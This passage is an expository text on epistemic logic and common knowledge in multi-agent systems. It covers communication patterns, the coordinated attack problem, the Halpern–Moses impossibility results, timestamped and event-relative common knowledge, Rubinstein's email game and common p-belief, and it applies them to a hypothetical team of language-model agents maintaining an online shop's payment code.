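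In the original model, nested knowledge also implied common knowledge. If one player knew that another knew p, some message about p had reached them both, and p was common knowledge between them. This inference fails in the four-agent line. The reviewer knows that the coder knows p, but the coder does not know whether the tester passed p on. But all four agents know p, so they will all make the same decision if it depends only on p, even though p is not common knowledge.

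If p can reach the last agent by two routes, that agent may know that one of two intermediaries has heard p, but not which one. This does not conflict with Kane and Naumov's Disjunction axiom, because the axiom covers disjunctions whose two parts lie on opposite sides of the observer, and here both intermediaries are on the same side. A reviewer in this position may therefore have to put a follow-up question to both intermediaries.

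Reading another agent's file differs from receiving a message, because the owner may not notice. In Pacuit and Parikh's *Reasoning about Communication Graphs* (2007), as Apt and colleagues describe it, one player reads a statement that another knows to be true, and the other player is unaware of the reading. The graph of who can read from whom is common knowledge, so the reader learns both the statement and that its owner knows it. Kane and Naumov report that the paper's logic is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given statement is valid in it, but that Pacuit and Parikh give no complete list of axioms.

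### Links that work only some of the time

In a real system, messages may travel along only some of the network's links in a given round. *Communication Pattern Logic* (Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2022) represents a round by a set of graphs called a communication pattern. Each graph shows one way the round could go, with an arrow wherever a message arrives. Agents always try to send everything they know. Each agent knows whom it heard from, but may not know which messages the others received.

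The model has an exact rule for what an agent knows afterwards. Write Ra for the set of agents that agent a hears from when the graph is R, always including a itself. Agent a cannot tell state w with graph R from state w′ with graph R′ if and only if

Ra = R′a, and no agent in Ra could tell w from w′ before the round.

The agent has heard from the same agents in both states, and the pooled observations of those agents do not distinguish the two. After the round, it knows everything that was distributed knowledge among the agents it heard from.

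The graph alone limits how fast information can spread, because information travels at most one link per round. In a line of ten agents, a discovery by the first cannot reach the last before the ninth round, however capable the agents are and however much they send.

What one agent knows about another's knowledge can depend on which graphs were possible, as well as on the graph that was realised. Suppose that p is true and that the planner knows this but the coder does not. In one system there is no link between them, and both know it, so the pattern contains only the graph without arrows. In a second system the planner's message may or may not arrive, so the pattern contains two graphs, and this time the message is lost. The realised graph is the same in both systems, and the coder receives nothing. The planner still knows in the first system that the coder is ignorant of p, but it loses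 this knowledge in the second, because for all it can tell the message arrived.

In gossip protocols, agents spread news by calling each other in pairs, and an agent can sometimes learn from a call it was not part of. In Castañeda and colleagues' version, exactly one call takes place in each round, and the two callers exchange all they know. If a team consists of a planner, a coder and a reviewer, a reviewer who is not in the call can infer that the other two talked. It does not learn what they said, but it knows that each now has the other's news. With a fourth agent, the reviewer cannot tell which of three possible calls took place without it. If a round may also pass without any call, even a reviewer in a team of three cannot tell whether the others have talked.

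Communication patterns are compact because they separate who hears whom from what they say. *Comparing the Update Expressivity of Communication Patterns and Action Models* (Castañeda, Rosenblueth and colleagues, 2023) translates them into the more common format, which lists each possible event together with its content. In a system with ten yes-or-no facts, a pattern of two graphs becomes 2,048 events. The translation has the same effect as the original pattern as long as each agent initially knows only its own facts.

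The drawback is that agents cannot choose what to send. Every message that arrives contains everything its sender knows. In the muddy children puzzle, a child who announces "I don't know whether I am muddy" says much less than it knows, and a communication pattern cannot express that. If the children told each other everything, each would hear at once whether it was muddy. Unlike in the reliable payment pipeline, silence conveys nothing about the facts, because the loss of a message does not depend on its content. The rule for what an agent knows after a round is therefore best read as the most that the links could have conveyed, and a team that exchanges summaries will usually learn less.

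### Banu's claims about three kinds of team

Banu sorts teams by topology and says what group knowledge each kind can attain. He holds that independent teams, which have no wires between the agents, have mutual knowledge only of the shared initial input and no path to common knowledge. These two claims are inconsistent under his own definitions. If every agent receives the same input unaltered, no agent can confuse two states in which the input differs. The input is then the same in every state along any chain of indistinguishable states, so whatever it contains is common knowledge. For example, a line in the instructions that every agent receives is common knowledge, provided that the agents can rule out having received different versions.

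Agents with no links between them can also have common knowledge of each other's ignorance. If only the planner can discover p, and everyone knows that it cannot pass p on, then it is common knowledge that the coder does not know p. Banu's claim is right in a narrower form. If what the planner learns during the job is unconnected to anything the other agents see, they cannot come to know it, so it cannot become common knowledge.

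For centralised teams, Banu says that the hub knows whatever follows from the workers' pooled outputs, while each worker sees only its own result until the hub broadcasts. The claim about the hub is true almost by definition, as long as no filter on the hub's incoming wires removes anything. But the outputs may contain far less than the workers know. If two workers return short summaries, and each omits a detail that contradicts the other's, the contradiction is distributed knowledge in the team, but the hub can't detect it because it has only the summaries.

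If the hub must send every worker all the results, delivery is certain, and everyone knows this, then the results become common knowledge even if the hub messages each worker separately. But if the hub chooses whom to tell, separate messages can give every worker the results without making them common knowledge. For that, the hub would have to use a channel on which the workers hear the message together.

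Banu's third kind is the decentralised team, whose members exchange messages with their peers over several rounds. He says that each round refines mutual knowledge toward common knowledge, but the models don't show a steady progression from one to the other. Suppose the planner, the coder and the reviewer stand in a line with two-way links, and each passes on everything it knows in every round. Delivery is certain, and everyone knows that it is. After one round the planner and the coder have common knowledge of p, and after two rounds all three do. Among the three, p becomes common knowledge as soon as it becomes mutual knowledge, because everyone knows the schedule and so knows when p must have reached everybody.

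By Apt and colleagues' theorem, no number of private messages about p makes p common knowledge if agents may stay silent. The theorem covers only messages that consist of facts, not acknowledgements such as "I know that you have received this". Acknowledgements do not produce common knowledge either if links can lose messages.

Even when communication is synchronous, meaning that agents share a sense of time and messages keep to known limits, a group can deepen its nested knowledge gradually, but only to a point. *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication* proves this for agents that cooperate fully in spreading new information. The greatest depth a group can reach without common knowledge depends on the group's size and the time elapsed, and a group that gets any deeper already has common knowledge. More rounds may therefore give a team only a few more levels or all of them at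 once, and Banu's topological classes do not distinguish these cases.

His classes do set an upper limit on what agents can observe. News cannot reach an agent that no path connects to its source, cannot arrive in fewer steps than there are links along the way, and cannot get past a set of channels that together carry none of it. To predict what the agents will know within that limit, a developer would have to add to the diagram which agents hear a message together, which messages they must pass on, and which links they believe might fail.

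## Why lost or delayed messages prevent common knowledge

A link that might fail can prevent a group from having common knowledge even when it delivers every message. The best-known example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in his 1978 notes on database systems.

### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no initial plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may get lost or captured. Even though he gets through every time on this particular night, the generals can never arrange the attack, no matter how long they exchange messages.

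General A sends the message "attack at dawn". When it arrives, B knows about the proposal, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B realises this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Once that arrives, A knows that B knows. But B doesn't know whether it arrived, and if it was lost, A still has no reason to attack. Halpern (2018) observes in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that each trip makes the generals' knowledge one level deeper. After ten trips they have ten levels, but the general who sent the tenth message doesn't know whether it arrived.

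The online shop has the same problem if one agent must release the code that passes a currency at the same moment as another upgrades the payment library, because customers can't pay with only one change in place. In lecture notes on computer systems, Dahlin asks whether messages and retries over an unreliable network can guarantee that two machines perform the same operation at the same time, such as moving a directory from one file server to another or moving $100 between two accounts. They can't, even if every message gets through and neither machine crashes.

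No exchange of messages can solve this problem. Suppose some exchange worked, and take one that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the exchange works, the other general must attack whether or not the message arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so an exchange with one fewer message would also work, which contradicts the assumption that this one needs the fewest. The generals also cannot coordinate without messages, because B would never hear of the attack.

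Halpern and Moses call this impossibility result a folk theorem and credit Yemini and Cohen (1979) with a detailed proof. They then split it into two theorems, which identify common knowledge as what the generals lack.

### A joint attack requires common knowledge

The first theorem is that, under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A protocol is a fixed rule that determines what each general does from his own history and the time on his clock. It is correct if neither general ever attacks alone.

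Suppose both generals are attacking. A cannot rule out any state in which he has the same history and clock reading as now. In every such state he attacks, because the rule gives the same action for the same history, and B attacks too, because the protocol is correct. So A knows that both are attacking, and the same reasoning applies to B. Every line in the indistinguishability graph from a state with a joint attack therefore leads to another such state. No chain of these lines can reach a state without a joint attack, so the attack is common knowledge.

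Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they don't follow a fixed rule in this sense. Halpern and Moses prove the theorem for fixed rules but say it extends easily to random ones if an agent's random draws are counted as part of its history.

The theorem is about guaranteed coordination. If the generals only require that when one attacks, the other will very probably attack too, a suitable protocol exists, provided that the chance of losing a message is known. Halpern explains that computer scientists often leave such probabilities out because real messages frequently fail due to congestion, which is extremely difficult to predict.

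### Removing the messages one at a time

Halpern and Moses's second theorem applies wherever communication is not guaranteed, which they define by two conditions:

- At any moment, it is possible that no further messages will arrive.
- An agent that receives nothing for some period cannot rule out that nobody else received anything in that period either.

Suppose two runs of such a system begin in the same way and have the same clock readings throughout, but messages arrive in one run and none arrive in the other. The theorem is that, at any given time, a group of two or more agents has common knowledge of exactly the same facts in both runs.

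The proof removes the messages one by one, starting with the last. Suppose the generals have exchanged ten messages and B sent the tenth. B has heard nothing since, so he can't rule out a state in which the tenth message never arrived. A line labelled B joins the actual state to that one. Two states joined by a line belong to the same connected part of the graph, so the same facts are common knowledge in both. In the second state, nine messages have arrived and A sent the ninth. A can't rule out a state in which only eight arrived, and so on. Ten steps lead to a state in which no message has arrived at all. (In a larger group, any member who did not receive the last message can take the sender's place in the argument.)

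Without messages the generals don't attack, so a joint attack is not common knowledge in that state. By the second theorem, no number of messages makes it common knowledge. By the first theorem, the only correct protocol is therefore one in which the generals never attack.

Some facts that don't depend on messages can still become common knowledge in such a system. In Halpern and Moses's example, all the processors can see one clock, so at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The generals could have attacked at dawn if they had agreed to do so before they separated. But what the planner discovers during the job cannot become common knowledge over links that might lose messages.

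Fagin and colleagues show that if each agent can be in only finitely many states, as is true of any real computer, some finite level of mutual knowledge is already equivalent to common knowledge. The second theorem still holds in such a system, so the agents cannot reach that finite level either. The generals' failure is therefore not due to common knowledge having infinitely many levels. The result also covers language-model agents, since a context of limited length can contain only finitely many different texts.

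### Messages that arrive late

Guaranteed delivery does not help if there is no limit on how long a message may take. The proof of the second theorem uses only the second condition, which still holds: an agent that has heard nothing can't rule out that everyone else is still waiting too. Halpern notes that in this case it can never be common knowledge that any message has been delivered.

A known limit on the delay is not enough for common knowledge either. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) considers a message that contains either "yes" or "no" and takes either one or two seconds to arrive. The receiver does not know when the sender sent it. Suppose the planner sends such a message to tell the coder whether the charge function needs a currency. Both agents know the two possible delays and can measure the time since they sent or received the message.

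| State of knowledge | When it is reached |
|---|---|
| The coder knows the answer | On receipt, 1 or 2 seconds after sending |
| The planner knows that the coder knows the answer | 2 seconds after sending |
| The coder knows that the planner knows this | 1 second after receipt |
| The planner knows that the coder knows that the planner knows that the coder knows the answer | 3 seconds after sending |

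The planner has to wait two seconds after sending the message to be sure it has arrived, because it may have been slow. The coder has to allow for a fast message. If the message took only one second, the planner won't be sure of its arrival until one second afterwards, so the coder must wait that long to be sure that the planner knows. The planner must still allow for a slow message, so it has to wait three seconds after sending to be sure that the coder's wait is over.

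Each further round of this reasoning takes another second. The planner reaches the kth level of "the planner knows that the coder knows" k + 1 seconds after sending the message. After an hour, it has reached level 3,599 but not level 3,600. Common knowledge requires every level at once, and at any moment some are still missing.

Each level of knowledge takes as long as the difference between the longest and shortest possible message delays. If messages took between ten seconds and ten seconds plus a millisecond, each level would take a millisecond. The agents would gain levels a thousand times faster but still never have them all. Fagin and colleagues point out that even one nanosecond of uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge.

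The indistinguishability graph gives the same result. Suppose the planner sent the message at noon and it took two seconds to arrive. The coder can't rule out that the planner sent it one second after noon and that it took one second. In that state, the planner couldn't rule out a two-second delivery and an arrival three seconds after noon. In that state, the coder couldn't rule out that the planner had sent the message two seconds after noon. Each pair of steps moves the sending time one second later, until the chain reaches a state in which the planner has not sent anything yet. Waiting makes the chain longer, but it still reaches such a state.

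Unknown delays can prevent common knowledge even when agents reply to each other. Gonczarowski and Moses study two agents that send each other a signal at every step, over links whose delays stay fixed throughout a run but are unknown at the start. The agents also don't know how far apart their clocks are. From the replies they may learn that a round trip takes three seconds, but not which direction takes one second and which takes two. As long as they can't tell, no new fact becomes common knowledge between them. But the shortest possible delay in this model is one second, so a two-second round trip must take one second each way. The agents then know each delay, and new common knowledge can arise.

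### Why everyone must learn it at once

When a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses deduce from this that all members must acquire new common knowledge at the same instant.

Suppose p is not common knowledge at one moment but is at the next, and the coder observes nothing new in between. At the second moment, the coder knows that p is common knowledge. What the coder knows depends only on what it has observed, so it must have known this at the first moment too. But an agent can know only what is true, so p must already have been common knowledge, which contradicts the assumption. The history of every agent in the group, including the coder, must therefore change at the exact moment p becomes common knowledge.

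Gonczarowski and Moses use two possible histories to show how uncertain timing prevents common knowledge. In both, the planner sends the message at noon by its own accurate clock. In the first, the message takes one second to arrive, and the coder's clock is also accurate. In the second, the message takes two seconds, but the coder's clock is one second slow, so it still shows one second past noon when the message arrives. The planner's experience is the same in both histories, and so is the coder's, except that everything happens to the coder one second later in the second history.

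Now suppose that in the first history the content becomes common knowledge at ten seconds past noon. Both agents then know that it is common knowledge. In the second history, the planner has observed the same things by that time, so it also knows that the content is common knowledge. But the coder is a second behind and has observed only what it had observed by nine seconds past noon in the first history, when the content was not yet common knowledge. So the planner would know that the content was common knowledge and the coder would not, which is impossible.

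Halpern and Moses argue that practically every real system has some uncertainty about when each processor started or how long each message takes. They prove that in such a system a fact can be common knowledge later only if it was common knowledge at the start. Taken literally, this applies to people too, since the muddy children don't all take in their father's words at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses add that two people who shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it.

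Gonczarowski and Moses respond by redefining common knowledge so that it no longer requires simultaneity, and other authors use weaker forms of it. Fagin and colleagues suggest measuring time in coarser units where the task allows. In their example, each child takes between eight and ten milliseconds to hear and process what the father says. A model in which they all hear him at once is good enough if the children only have to answer his questions correctly, but not if they have to answer at exactly the same instant. Similarly, a developer can treat the shop's two releases as simultaneous if a gap of half a second between them would do no harm.

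### Conditions under which common knowledge can arise

The simplest exception is a channel with an exactly known delay. If the planner's message takes exactly two seconds and everyone knows this, it becomes common knowledge two seconds after the planner sends it, when the coder receives it and the planner can tell from its clock that it has arrived. A broadcast to the whole team works the same way. The delays to the coder and the reviewer may differ, as long as everyone knows both exactly, and common knowledge then arises when the later copy arrives. But Halpern and Moses also use the term "synchronous broadcast" for a channel that delivers all copies within some known interval. If the agents don't know when in that interval each copy arrives, the channel gives them only a weaker form of common knowledge.

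Agents can gain common knowledge despite uncertain delays if they date their messages and all read the same clock. Suppose the planner dates its message noon, and everyone knows that messages never take more than two seconds. At two seconds past noon, it becomes common knowledge that the planner sent the message, even though only the coder knows how long it took. Without the date, the coder couldn't work out when the planner sent the message, even with a shared clock. If they didn't share a clock, the two histories above would still be possible, because a message dated noon would look the same in both. According to Halpern and Moses, clocks that agree only to within a known margin are not enough.

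The third exception is the common memory that makes all the levels of group knowledge equivalent. Processors whose knowledge consists of what is in that memory all have the same view in any given state, so if one of them can't tell two states apart, none can. Any state that can be reached through a chain of lines can therefore be reached directly. Each processor already knows everything they could learn by pooling their observations, and all of it is common knowledge. The common memory also meets the requirement of simultaneity, because a change to it changes every processor's view at once.

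When the payment team shares a file, each agent works from its own copy, so a change to the file doesn't reach all the agents' contexts at the same moment. Suppose the planner writes the new currency requirement into the file at 10:00, the coder reads it at 10:02 and the reviewer reads it at 10:05. After 10:05 all three contexts contain the requirement, but the reviewer can't tell whether the coder last read the file before or after the planner changed it.

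To come closer to common memory, the software would have to insert the current file into every agent's context at the same moment and prevent changes to it until every agent had finished its step. The file's contents would then be common knowledge during that step, even if each agent also had private information. The levels of knowledge would still differ for anything outside the file.

A limit on the number of failures can also make common knowledge possible, if the agents communicate in synchronized rounds. Suppose the planner, the coder and the reviewer tell each other in every round what they have heard, and at most one of them can crash. In the first round each announces that it is ready for the release, and nobody crashes. All three now know that everyone is ready. But the planner can't rule out that the coder crashed after writing to the planner and before writing to the reviewer,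 which would leave the reviewer not knowing that the coder was ready. The team needs a second round before its working members have common knowledge that everyone was ready.

Halpern reports that a group in which up to t members may crash generally needs t + 1 rounds to guarantee a simultaneous decision, even in runs where nobody crashes. Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses showed that early failures can let the group decide sooner. If all t crash in the first round without sending anything, the others immediately know who has failed and can decide after one more round.

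### Retries, timeouts and summaries in agent software

Halpern and Moses wrote about processors, so applying their theorems to language-model agents is an inference, and whether it holds depends largely on how the particular framework works.

Retries make message loss less likely but still possible, as with the very reliable links in the payment pipeline, so the second theorem still applies. If a framework retries until it succeeds, on a network that eventually delivers, messages are no longer lost, but there is no limit on how long they can take, which also prevents common knowledge. Agents that run inside a single program are better off if the program passes each message directly to the receiver and stops the whole job when this fails, because no agent then continues working after a message has been lost. However, the agents must also know that the program works this way, and the uncertainty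 about timing remains.

In a system without limits on speed or delay, Halpern points out, agents that have heard nothing from another agent can't know whether it has failed or is just slow. A timeout alone doesn't settle the question. If a hub stops waiting for a worker after a minute, the worker may still be running and may even finish the release that the hub has since given to another agent. A timeout is more useful when the framework enforces it by stopping the worker at the deadline and blocking any later action it takes. The hub can then be sure that nothing more will happen, provided all the worker's earlier actions have been reported.

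Language-model agents have a further difficulty with solutions that depend on a clock. A processor with a clock can detect that two seconds have passed, but a model has only the text it receives at each step. Unless the software writes the current time into that text, a dated message is of little use. Even then, the time goes out of date while the model produces its answer.

Numbered rounds avoid this. The software holds all messages until every agent has finished its current step, then delivers them together and writes the new round number into every agent's context. If delivery never fails and the agents know the rules, they can treat a message to the whole team as common knowledge in the round after it was sent, as long as the task doesn't depend on timing within a round. However, the whole team has to wait for its slowest member. Agents that run asynchronously, each reading its messages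 when it reaches its next step, avoid the wait but lose the known limit on delay.

Even if every message is delivered, an agent may lose what it received when its context is summarized. If the coder's summary keeps the currency requirement but the planner can't tell that it did, the requirement is still not common knowledge, because the planner can't rule out that the coder has lost it. A limited context thus has the same effect as an unreliable link between an agent and its later self. A developer can fix this by storing the requirement in a part of the context that the software never shortens, and telling all the agents that it is kept there.

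## Weaker forms of shared knowledge and the joint actions they support

Most teams of agents cannot acquire new common knowledge, but few tasks require it. The more closely agents must coordinate their actions, the more they must know about each other. Taking turns requires much less of this knowledge than acting at the same instant, and several useful kinds of joint action require an intermediate amount.

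### Taking turns and acting at once

*Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2012) studies groups that respond to a trigger, an outside event that nobody can foresee. Every agent must respond if the trigger occurs, and none may respond otherwise. In one version of the task, the responses must come in a fixed order. For example, Charlie deposits money whenever he likes, Bob signs a contract after the deposit, and Alice delivers the goods after Bob signs.

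When Alice delivers, she must know that Bob knows about the deposit. Her actions depend only on her observations, so she delivers in every state that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. The agents always follow the order, so Bob has already signed in all of those states. Bob signs only when he knows about the deposit, because otherwise he would also sign in some state without one. As long as he remembers it, he still knows when Alice delivers. With more agents, the chain of nested knowledge grows, because the last agent must know that the one before it knows, and so on back to the first.

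All of this knowledge is about agents earlier in the order, and agents get it from messages passed forward. In the lossy payment pipeline, each agent that had the note knew that the agents before it had it too. That is enough for the agents to take turns. If a note gets lost, the job stalls, but no agent acts too early. A strictly sequential pipeline can therefore run without common knowledge.

If message delays have no limit, agents can get this nested knowledge only through a chain of messages that passes through them in order. A shared clock and known limits on delay allow other arrangements. For example, Charlie can write to Bob and Alice at the same time, and Alice can wait until Bob's copy must have arrived.

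Adding a deadline can reverse who needs to know what. Suppose Alice must deliver no more than three days after Bob signs. Ben-Zvi and Moses point out that news of the signing could take a week to reach Alice, so only Bob can ensure that they meet the deadline. He must not sign until he knows that Alice has delivered or will deliver in time. Similarly, if the payment library must be upgraded no more than an hour after the shop's new code is released, the agent that releases the code needs to know that the other agent has upgraded the library or will do so in time. In a pipeline without return wires, the releasing agent can know this only if the hand-off has a known time limit.

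If all the agents must respond at the same instant, they need common knowledge of the trigger, as the generals did. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that, in a system with a shared clock and known delay limits, some agent must learn of the trigger early enough to guarantee that its messages will reach all the others by the time they act. If messages never take more than five minutes, a hub can do this by telling its workers at noon to act at 12:05.

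Many parallel tasks fall between these two. Suppose one coder rewrites the part of the shop that sends the currency, and another rewrites the part that receives it. They needn't commit their changes at the same moment, but neither change is useful without the other. Each coder must count on the other to commit eventually, and messages that only pass forward along a pipeline don't ensure this.

### Within a minute, eventually, or at a stated time

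Halpern and Moses define three weaker forms of common knowledge that agents can attain without acting simultaneously.

A group has *bounded* common knowledge of a fact if, within some interval of fixed length that includes the present, every member comes to know both the fact and that the group has bounded common knowledge of it. A broadcast produces this if all copies arrive within, say, a minute of each other. It suits decisions that agents must make within a fixed time of one another. Halpern and Moses give the example of a distributed database whose sites record a new transaction at slightly different times, so their histories briefly disagree. The shop could likewise handle its two releases by closing the checkout for that minute.

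*Eventual* common knowledge drops the time limit. Each member at some point knows both the fact and that the group has eventual common knowledge of it. A broadcast that is certain to reach everyone produces it, however long delivery takes. It is enough for two coders that must end up using the same name for the new currency field, if one can adopt the name hours after the other.

With *timestamped* common knowledge, each member knows the fact when its own clock shows a stated time. Suppose messages take at most two seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. The planner can send a message at noon by its own clock, stating that the message will arrive by 12:00:03 on both clocks. The planner and the coder can then each switch to the new payment call when their own clock shows 12:00:03. Halpern and Moses recommend this form for protocols that work in phases, with the phase number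 in place of the clock reading. An agent team that works in numbered rounds can use it to start a new stage in round 8, even if some agents begin that round later than others.

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. If they agree exactly, it amounts to full common knowledge at the stated time. If they agree to within a second, it implies bounded common knowledge with an interval of one second. If each clock merely reaches the stated time at some point, it implies only eventual common knowledge.

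Eventual common knowledge is the weakest of these forms, but agents cannot always reach it through unreliable messages. Suppose the two generals acknowledge each other's messages forever and every messenger happens to get through. They eventually reach every level of mutual knowledge, but never eventual common knowledge of the plan. Halpern and Moses conclude that no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. Similarly, if the two coders' messages may get lost, no exchange of messages can guarantee that one change never goes in without the other.

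Agents can stop together more easily than they can start together. In another example from Halpern and Moses, two processors with perfectly synchronized clocks send each other an "OK" at every tick, as long as all earlier ones have arrived on time. If one goes missing, the processor that should have received it stops sending, and the other detects this by the next tick. The failure therefore becomes bounded common knowledge, with an interval of one tick, even though the link can lose messages. This works because the processors signal a failure by not sending a message, and the link can't lose that signal. Two agents could use the same method to make sure that both stop work within a tick of each other if the link between them fails.

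### Knowledge at each agent's own step

Gonczarowski and Moses ask what each agent knows at an event chosen for that agent, rather than how far apart in time the agents learn something. For example, the planner's event could be sending a message and the coder's could be receiving it. A fact is then event-relative common knowledge if both events happen, the planner knows the fact when sending, the coder knows the fact when receiving, the planner knows when sending that the coder will know the fact on receipt, and so on without end.

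For example, suppose two generals want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are right. Each must start preparing at least an hour before sundown. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions are right and sends an emissary to the other. The emissary is sure to arrive, but the trip takes one to two hours. The generals have no clocks and can recognize only sunrise, noon and sundown.

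As with the message that took one or two seconds, the uncertain delay prevents ordinary common knowledge. If the generals waited for it, they wouldn't begin to prepare until sundown. Instead, the first general can start preparing when she sends the emissary with good news, and the second can start when the emissary arrives. The news is event-relative common knowledge at those two events, and both leave plenty of time to prepare.

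This depends on co-occurrence, which means that in every possible history either both events happen or neither does. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that co-occurrence is necessary and sufficient for the sending and receipt of a message to give the two agents event-relative common knowledge of its content. It is sufficient because the sender, on sending the message, and the receiver, on receiving it, can each rule out every history in which the message is never sent. By co-occurrence, both events happen in all the remaining histories, so every chain of indistinguishable histories stays among those in which the message is sent and received. If the sender sends the message only when its content is true, the content holds in all of them too.

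The time between the events doesn't matter. Gonczarowski and Moses mention a carrier pigeon that takes seven to eight hours, and a letter in *Back to the Future Part II* that arrives after 70 years, when its writer is long dead.

In a hand-off with guaranteed delivery, the planner can therefore rely on the coder's knowledge before the coder has it. Gonczarowski and Moses analyze a game in which the first player must start her attack by period 49, but her message takes at least 50 periods to reach the second player, whose deadline is period 99. In the best equilibrium, both still attack whenever conditions are right, even though the second player has heard nothing when the first one starts. The planner could likewise schedule tonight's release as soon as it has sent the note, provided the coder is certain to get the note and finish the change in time.

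The fact in the note must still be true when the coder reads it. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a message saying "it is raining today" that is sent on a rainy Monday and arrives on a sunny Tuesday, when it is false. "The tests pass" can go out of date in the same way, but "version 12 passed the tests at 10:00" stays true. For a language-model agent, the receiving event should be the step at which the note enters its context. If the software might discard or shorten the note before then, sending and reading do not co-occur, even if the network is reliable.

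A single message is not always enough, even when delivery is guaranteed. In another of these games, the second player may never enter the game, and only messages sent at the start arrive in time. The first player immediately tells the second whether conditions are right, and the second, if present, immediately sends "I'm alive!". The first attacks only if conditions are right and she receives this message, and the second attacks only if he hears that conditions are right. Neither message is a reply to the other, but together they ensure that either both players attack or neither does. A hub that cannot be sure its worker has started is in a similar position.

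If a message might get lost, there is a history in which the planner sends it and the coder never receives it, so co-occurrence fails. An acknowledgement doesn't solve the problem, because it can get lost too. Gonczarowski and Moses don't regard this as a flaw in their definition, because they argue that the benefits of common knowledge can also disappear when delivery is unreliable. A game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how this can happen.

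### A hundred confirmations without coordination

In a version of Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) set in the online shop, one agent maintains the payment library and another maintains the shop's code. On three nights out of four, both should keep the old version. On the fourth, both should switch to the new one. Each agent scores 1 if both make the right choice and 0 if both make the wrong one. If only one agent switches, that agent loses 2 points and the other scores 0.

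Only the library agent learns which kind of night it is. On a switch night, its software automatically sends a message to the code agent, whose software automatically confirms receipt. The library agent's software then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, so the two programs send an average of a hundred messages between them. Each agent then sees how many messages its own software has sent and must decide whether to switch.

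Suppose the library agent keeps the old version on nights when that is the right choice. If both agents maximize their expected scores, and this is common knowledge between them, they will never switch. The argument starts with the case where the code agent has received no messages, then works up through larger numbers of messages.

| Agent | Messages it has sent | What may have happened | Chance that the other agent keeps the old version | Most it can expect from switching |
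|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 0 | It is not a switch night, or the first message got lost | at least 99.7% | −1.99 |
| Library agent | 1 | Its message got lost, or the confirmation did | at least 50.3% | −0.51 |
| Code agent | 1 | Its confirmation got lost, or the next message did | at least 50.3% | −0.51 |
| Library agent | 2 | Its second message got lost, or the confirmation did | at least 50.3% | −0.51 |

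The code agent that has received nothing almost certainly faces an ordinary night, so it keeps the old version. Out of 10,000 switch nights, the library agent's first message gets lost on 100. On 99 of the other 9,900, the message arrives but the confirmation gets lost. So on 199 nights the library agent has sent exactly one message, and on 100 of those the code agent has received nothing and won't switch. Switching would bring the library agent at most (99 × 1 − 100 × 2)/199, or about −0.51 points on average, whereas keeping the old version on a switch night never scores below 0. So the library agent keeps the old version, even though it knows that this is the wrong choice.

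The code agent that has sent one confirmation faces the same odds that its message was lost, and the previous step showed that the library agent won't switch in that case, so the code agent doesn't switch either. The same reasoning applies however many messages have gone through. After a hundred messages, the agents have about a hundred levels of knowledge that it is a switch night, but they still keep the old version. Each scores 0.75 a night on average, compared with 1 if the kind of night were common knowledge. A more reliable network doesn't help, because an agent waiting for a reply always finds it slightly more likely that its own message was lost than that the reply was.

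The agents would do better without the confirmations. If the library agent sends one message and switches, and the code agent switches whenever that message arrives, the library agent can expect 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 points on a switch night. Neither agent could do better by changing only its own rule. Across all nights, the library agent averages 0.9925 points and the code agent averages 0.9975.

The result also depends on how much an agent loses by switching alone. If the loss were half a point, the library agent in the second row could expect to gain up to 49/199, or about 0.25 points, from switching. The argument would then stop at that row, and both agents could switch once the first message had arrived. Adding levels of knowledge is therefore a poor way to prepare for a joint action if an agent that acts alone loses as much as it would gain from acting together.

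### Common belief with a stated probability

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a more useful measure in the same year. An agent p-believes a fact if, given what it has observed, the fact has a probability of at least p, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the task. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. In the shop game, an agent that believes the other will switch with probability q can expect q − 2(1 − q) points from switching on a switch night. This is positive if q is above 2/3, so the agents need common p-belief with p a little above 2/3.

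The single message easily provides it. Once the message has arrived, the code agent is certain that it is a switch night and that the library agent knows this. The library agent is 99 per cent sure that the message arrived. If it did, the code agent knows how sure the library agent is, so the library agent is also 99 per cent sure that the code agent knows this. The probability doesn't shrink at higher levels, because every level depends on whether that one message arrived. The fact that it is a switch night is therefore common 0.99-belief.

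Automatic confirmations undo this by adding a new uncertainty at every level. An agent waiting for a reply assigns a probability of only 49.7 per cent to its last message having arrived. A library agent that has sent one message therefore doesn't believe with probability 2/3 that the code agent knows what kind of night it is. That uncertainty weakens the code agent's belief at the next level, and so on up the chain. With confirmations, the agents never have common 2/3-belief that it is a switch night, however many messages arrive.

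The lossy payment pipeline does much better by this measure. Each hop had a 1 per cent loss, so once the note had reached everyone, each agent was at least 98 per cent sure that all three had it, and the new requirement was already common 0.98-belief. The team could act on that if an agent going ahead alone would do little harm.

How high p must be depends on the stakes. If an agent loses 2 points by acting alone and gains 1 by acting together, the threshold is 2/3. If it loses 99 points by acting alone, the threshold is 0.99, and a pipeline that provides only 0.98 is not enough. Gonczarowski and Moses show that in their attack games, agents need event-relative common knowledge when failure carries an infinite penalty. When the penalty is finite, an event-relative version of common p-belief takes its place. A developer can therefore reduce what the agents need to know by making it easier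 to undo an action that one agent took alone.

### How people judge what others know

People often coordinate without counting levels of knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which participants imagined that they were hunters. They could try to meet a partner and catch large prey together, or settle for small prey alone. They were more likely to choose the joint hunt when a public smoke signal announced the large prey than when they learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

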